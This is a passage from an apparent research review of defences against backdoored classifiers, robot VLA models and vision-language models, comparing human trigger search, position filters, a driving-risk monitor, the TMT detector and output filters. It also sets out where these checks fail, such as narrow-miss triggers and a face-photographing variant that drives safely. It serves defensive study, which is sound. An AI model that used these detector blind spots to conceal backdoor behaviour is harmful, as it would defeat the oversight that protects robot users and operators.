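People can help find a backdoor when software gives them something useful to look at. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) asked 15 people with a computer-science background but little knowledge of backdoors to judge whether image classifiers contained one. The participants worked in three groups of five, each group using a different tool. They saw ten labelled examples and then judged 50 classifiers.

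The main tool makes the classifier less sensitive to tiny changes, then alters pictures until the classifier misclassifies them. With a backdoored classifier, the altered pictures tend to contain dense spots of colour, often in the trigger's colours. The participant picks a suspicious spot, pastes it onto other pictures, and checks whether the classifier's output changes.

| What the group used | Correct judgements | Approximate d′ |
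|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures from the less sensitive classifier | 89% | 2.5 |
| Altered pictures from the original classifier | 68% | 0.9 |
| Heat maps of clean pictures | 52% | 0.1 |

The d′ values are valid only if people made mistakes equally often on clean and backdoored classifiers, and Sun and colleagues don't report whether they did. One skilled participant could also have noticeably raised the average in a group of five.

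The heat maps marked the parts of a picture that influenced the classifier most. None of the pictures contained the trigger, and the participants did about as well as chance. Similarly, an owner won't learn much about the arm by studying a kitchen where the cup is upright.

Pasting the spots that participants suspected onto other pictures tested whether they were triggers. The spots chosen by the most successful group changed the answers of backdoored classifiers 97% of the time, compared with 6% for clean classifiers. This difference let a person with the tool tell a trigger from a harmless detail.

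Sun and colleagues studied only patches, and they say their method doesn't apply directly to other kinds of trigger. One of their experiments suggests that a trigger that suits the picture would be harder to find. When they used a black-and-white patch on pictures of pandas, no clear spot of colour appeared. They still found marks that set off the backdoor, but they had far more practice than their participants.

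### Checking where the robot goes

Checking the robot's movements requires no knowledge of the trigger. An and colleagues tested a filter that rejects a run if the arm's final position is too far from the target. They applied it to both variants of FlowHijack, the fixed pose and the narrow miss. The failure rates before filtering match those for the object-state trigger on LIBERO-Goal. The table gives the share of triggered tasks that still failed without being rejected.

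| Distance allowed | Fixed pose | Narrow miss |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% |
| 1 m | 82.2% | 91.1% |
| 0.5 m | 51.1% | 86.7% |
| 0.1 m | 17.8% | 82.2% |

The filter's strictest setting lowered success on ordinary tasks by less than one point. However, the filter needs the target's location, which a simulator provides but a kitchen robot would need a second system to find. The filter also can't distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary mistake that leaves the arm in the wrong place, so a rejected run is a reason to start changing objects in the scene rather than proof of an attack.

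Liu and colleagues fitted one of their small wheeled robots with a monitor that scores how risky its driving is and stops it if the score goes above 50. In 20 test cases, the monitor cut the attack success rate (the share of cases in which the harmful behaviour occurred) from 95% to 25%. With so few cases, the true rate with the monitor could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Ordinary performance fell by 10%.

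The trigger in those tests was a printed picture of a dog, but a monitor that watches the driving should work equally well if the trigger is a tomato or a phone. However, it can detect only unsafe driving. In another version of the attack, the robot photographed people's faces and sent the pictures to the attacker, which a robot can do while driving safely.

*TMT* (2026) describes a more general detector for VLAs. It uses two copies of the suspect model, one left unchanged and one trained on normal runs to reproduce the first copy's movements. If the copies later disagree strongly, the backdoor may have activated. The detector learns only from normal runs, so it needs no example of the trigger, and it is meant to work on tasks it was not trained on. On a real robot, it detected every activation and rejected no normal runs. A perfect score is weak evidence unless it comes from many trials,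 since even 50 normal runs without a false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

### Checking what a model writes

Defenders have more to examine when a model answers in words. Tran and Nguyen adapted two older defences to models that describe pictures or answer questions about them, and found that several attacks were much easier to detect than people had thought.

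One defence mixes a suspect picture with other pictures and compares the model's answers. Mixing a beach into a picture of a kitchen should change the description, but a backdoored model may keep giving the attacker's answer if the kitchen picture contains the trigger. Tran and Nguyen used five mixed copies of each picture and measured how predictable the wording of each answer was. Predictability varied a lot for clean pictures and very little for triggered ones. This difference separated nearly all the triggered pictures from the clean ones for two attacks, AnyDoor and ShadowCast.

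The other is a version of ONION, the filter that missed nearly all the written triggers in the tests on prompts. Tran and Nguyen applied it to the model's answers instead, where it removes words that don't belong in the sentence. The ASR, here the share of triggered pictures that produced the attacker's text, fell from 98.2% to 1.8% for an attack called TrojVLM and from 93.2% to 2.9% for one called VLOOD. ONION can therefore be very effective at removing the attacker's text from answers, even though it did badly at detecting triggers in prompts.

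Tran and Nguyen conclude that the field has greatly overestimated how stealthy these attacks are. They then present their own attack, which they say gets past both defences. Neither defence transfers directly to the kitchen arm, which outputs seven numbers rather than sentences.

### Which checks depend on a patch

A defence that works on stickers may do nothing about an upside-down cup, so it matters what each one assumes.

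| Defence | What it examines | Does it assume a small fixed patch? |
|---|---|---|
| Final-position filter (An and colleagues) | Where the arm ends up | No |
| Further clean training (An and colleagues) | Nothing, since it changes the model | No |
| Driving-risk monitor (Liu and colleagues) | How the vehicle drives | No |
| *TMT* | The model's movements | It learns without examples of any trigger |
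| *TrustVLA* | Uncertainty inside the model | No, but the trigger must be compact |
| Bera (Li, Fu and colleagues) | Attention inside the model | No, but the trigger must be in an area it can mask |
| Trigger reconstruction (Xu and colleagues) | Differences from a clean model | It assumes a small, compact mark |
| Altered pictures (Sun and colleagues) | Spots that change the classifier's answers | Yes, though the patch can move |
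| Mixed pictures (Tran and Nguyen) | How much the answers vary | No, but the trigger must survive the mixing |
| Word filter (Tran and Nguyen) | Odd words in the answer | No |

A defence that makes no assumptions may still fail on ordinary objects. The attacks that Tran and Nguyen detected used patches or faint noise, and a bold patch may survive mixing with a second picture better than the outline of a cup does. Tests on object states seem to be rare. In the two clearest, by An and colleagues, the position filter stopped fewer than one in five of the narrow misses, and more than half of the triggered tasks still failed after further training.
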